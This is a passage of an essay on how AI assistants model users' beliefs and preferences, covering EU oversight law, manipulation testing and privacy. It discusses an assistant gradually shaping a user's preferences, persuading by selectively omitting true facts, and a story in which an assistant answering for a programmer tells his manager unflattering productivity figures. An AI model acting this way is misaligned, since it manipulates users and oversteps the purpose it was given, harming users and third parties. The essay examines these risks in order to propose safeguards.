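Only the first question is the user's to decide. On the others, neither side's confidence should count for much, and both may have to change their positions. A general limit on how far each side can move from its starting position, such as Li and Song's budgets, doesn't help here, because a side that starts with the wrong date should adopt the right one.

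The assistant can respect the user's authority without accepting the user's factual claims. If the user insists that the tax is due in 12 days, the assistant can record that belief in its user model, keep the correct date in its own model, and show the user the letter. Keeping the two models separate, as Kambhampati proposed, lets an AI remember a disagreement without treating it as resolved. The user may still decide to pay late, as long as they know the real deadline, because that is a matter of preference.

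Some questions that look like matters of opinion have a factual part. Glickman and Sharot say there is no definitive right answer to which of six faces belongs to a financial manager. But they also cite figures showing that only 44.3% of US financial managers are men. A set of pictures in which 85% are White men therefore gives a false impression of the profession.

A single user can't always decide what a word means. In an emergency department, "urgent" determines who sees a doctor first, so a nurse who prefers another definition should raise it with the hospital instead of teaching it to the software.

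The hardest cases are preferences that the AI has helped to form. Suppose that after six months the user sincerely agrees that pushy messages are urgent. The assistant should respect the user's preferences, but the user may have absorbed this one from the assistant without noticing, as people absorbed the bias of Glickman and Sharot's algorithm. People also change their minds for good reasons, so the assistant shouldn't dismiss every preference that changed through use. It could show the user some of their earliest labels beside recent ones and ask which they stand by. If the user knows what has changed and still prefers the new definition, the assistant should follow it.

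### Limits on influence and on records

European law relies on people to catch an AI's mistakes. As Vicente and Matute explain, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires human supervision of AI in high-impact areas, and expects users to understand how reliable a tool is and how it may be biased. The General Data Protection Regulation protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing. But current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision. A supervisor who has gradually taken on the AI's bias would formally meet the requirement but miss the errors they are meant to catch.

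Vicente and Matute's results suggest that telling users how often the system is wrong, instead of how often it is right, would be an easy improvement. Glickman and Sharot emphasise reducing the bias in the AI itself. Before releasing a model, developers can also test how strongly it influences people. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, for example, includes assessments of harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons. Such assessments focus on serious misuse, so they could easily miss an assistant that slowly shifts what one person means by "urgent".

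Limits on an AI's influence are harder to set when the AI has a model of what the user believes. It needs that model to find the one fact that would clear up a misunderstanding, but the model would also help it find the fact most likely to persuade the user. Under model reconciliation, the AI can't make false statements, but it can choose which true ones to leave out. It would be reasonable to add a rule that the user can always ask for the facts that count against the AI's recommendation.

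One of the stories by Weisz and colleagues shows how much information such a system may request. An overworked programmer gives his new assistant access to his inbox, and it then requests access to his files, his calendar, his team's planning board and the company's code. He hesitates over the code but grants everything because he needs the help. The assistant lets him choose whether it acts for him or only drafts things for his review, and he can change this later.

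Later, while the programmer is concentrating, the assistant answers his manager's messages for him. It tells her that the team is completing 35 to 40 units of work a week, well below its historical average of 60 to 65, and she asks whether they are all slacking off. Weisz and colleagues present this story as the utopian one. Everything the assistant said was true, and the programmer had told it to handle things on its own, but he probably didn't expect it to compare his team unfavourably with its past.

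Letting users read and correct their profile wouldn't have prevented this, because nothing in the profile was wrong. The assistant would also have needed a limit on whom it may tell and for what purpose. Such a limit might let the mail assistant use the profile to sort mail and explain the sorting, but not to answer questions from the user's employer.

Other people's information needs protection as well. The assistant has to read messages from the user's colleagues and clients to learn who is waiting for a reply, and it may save conclusions about these people, such as that one client always exaggerates deadlines. The user can find and delete that conclusion, but the client doesn't know it exists.
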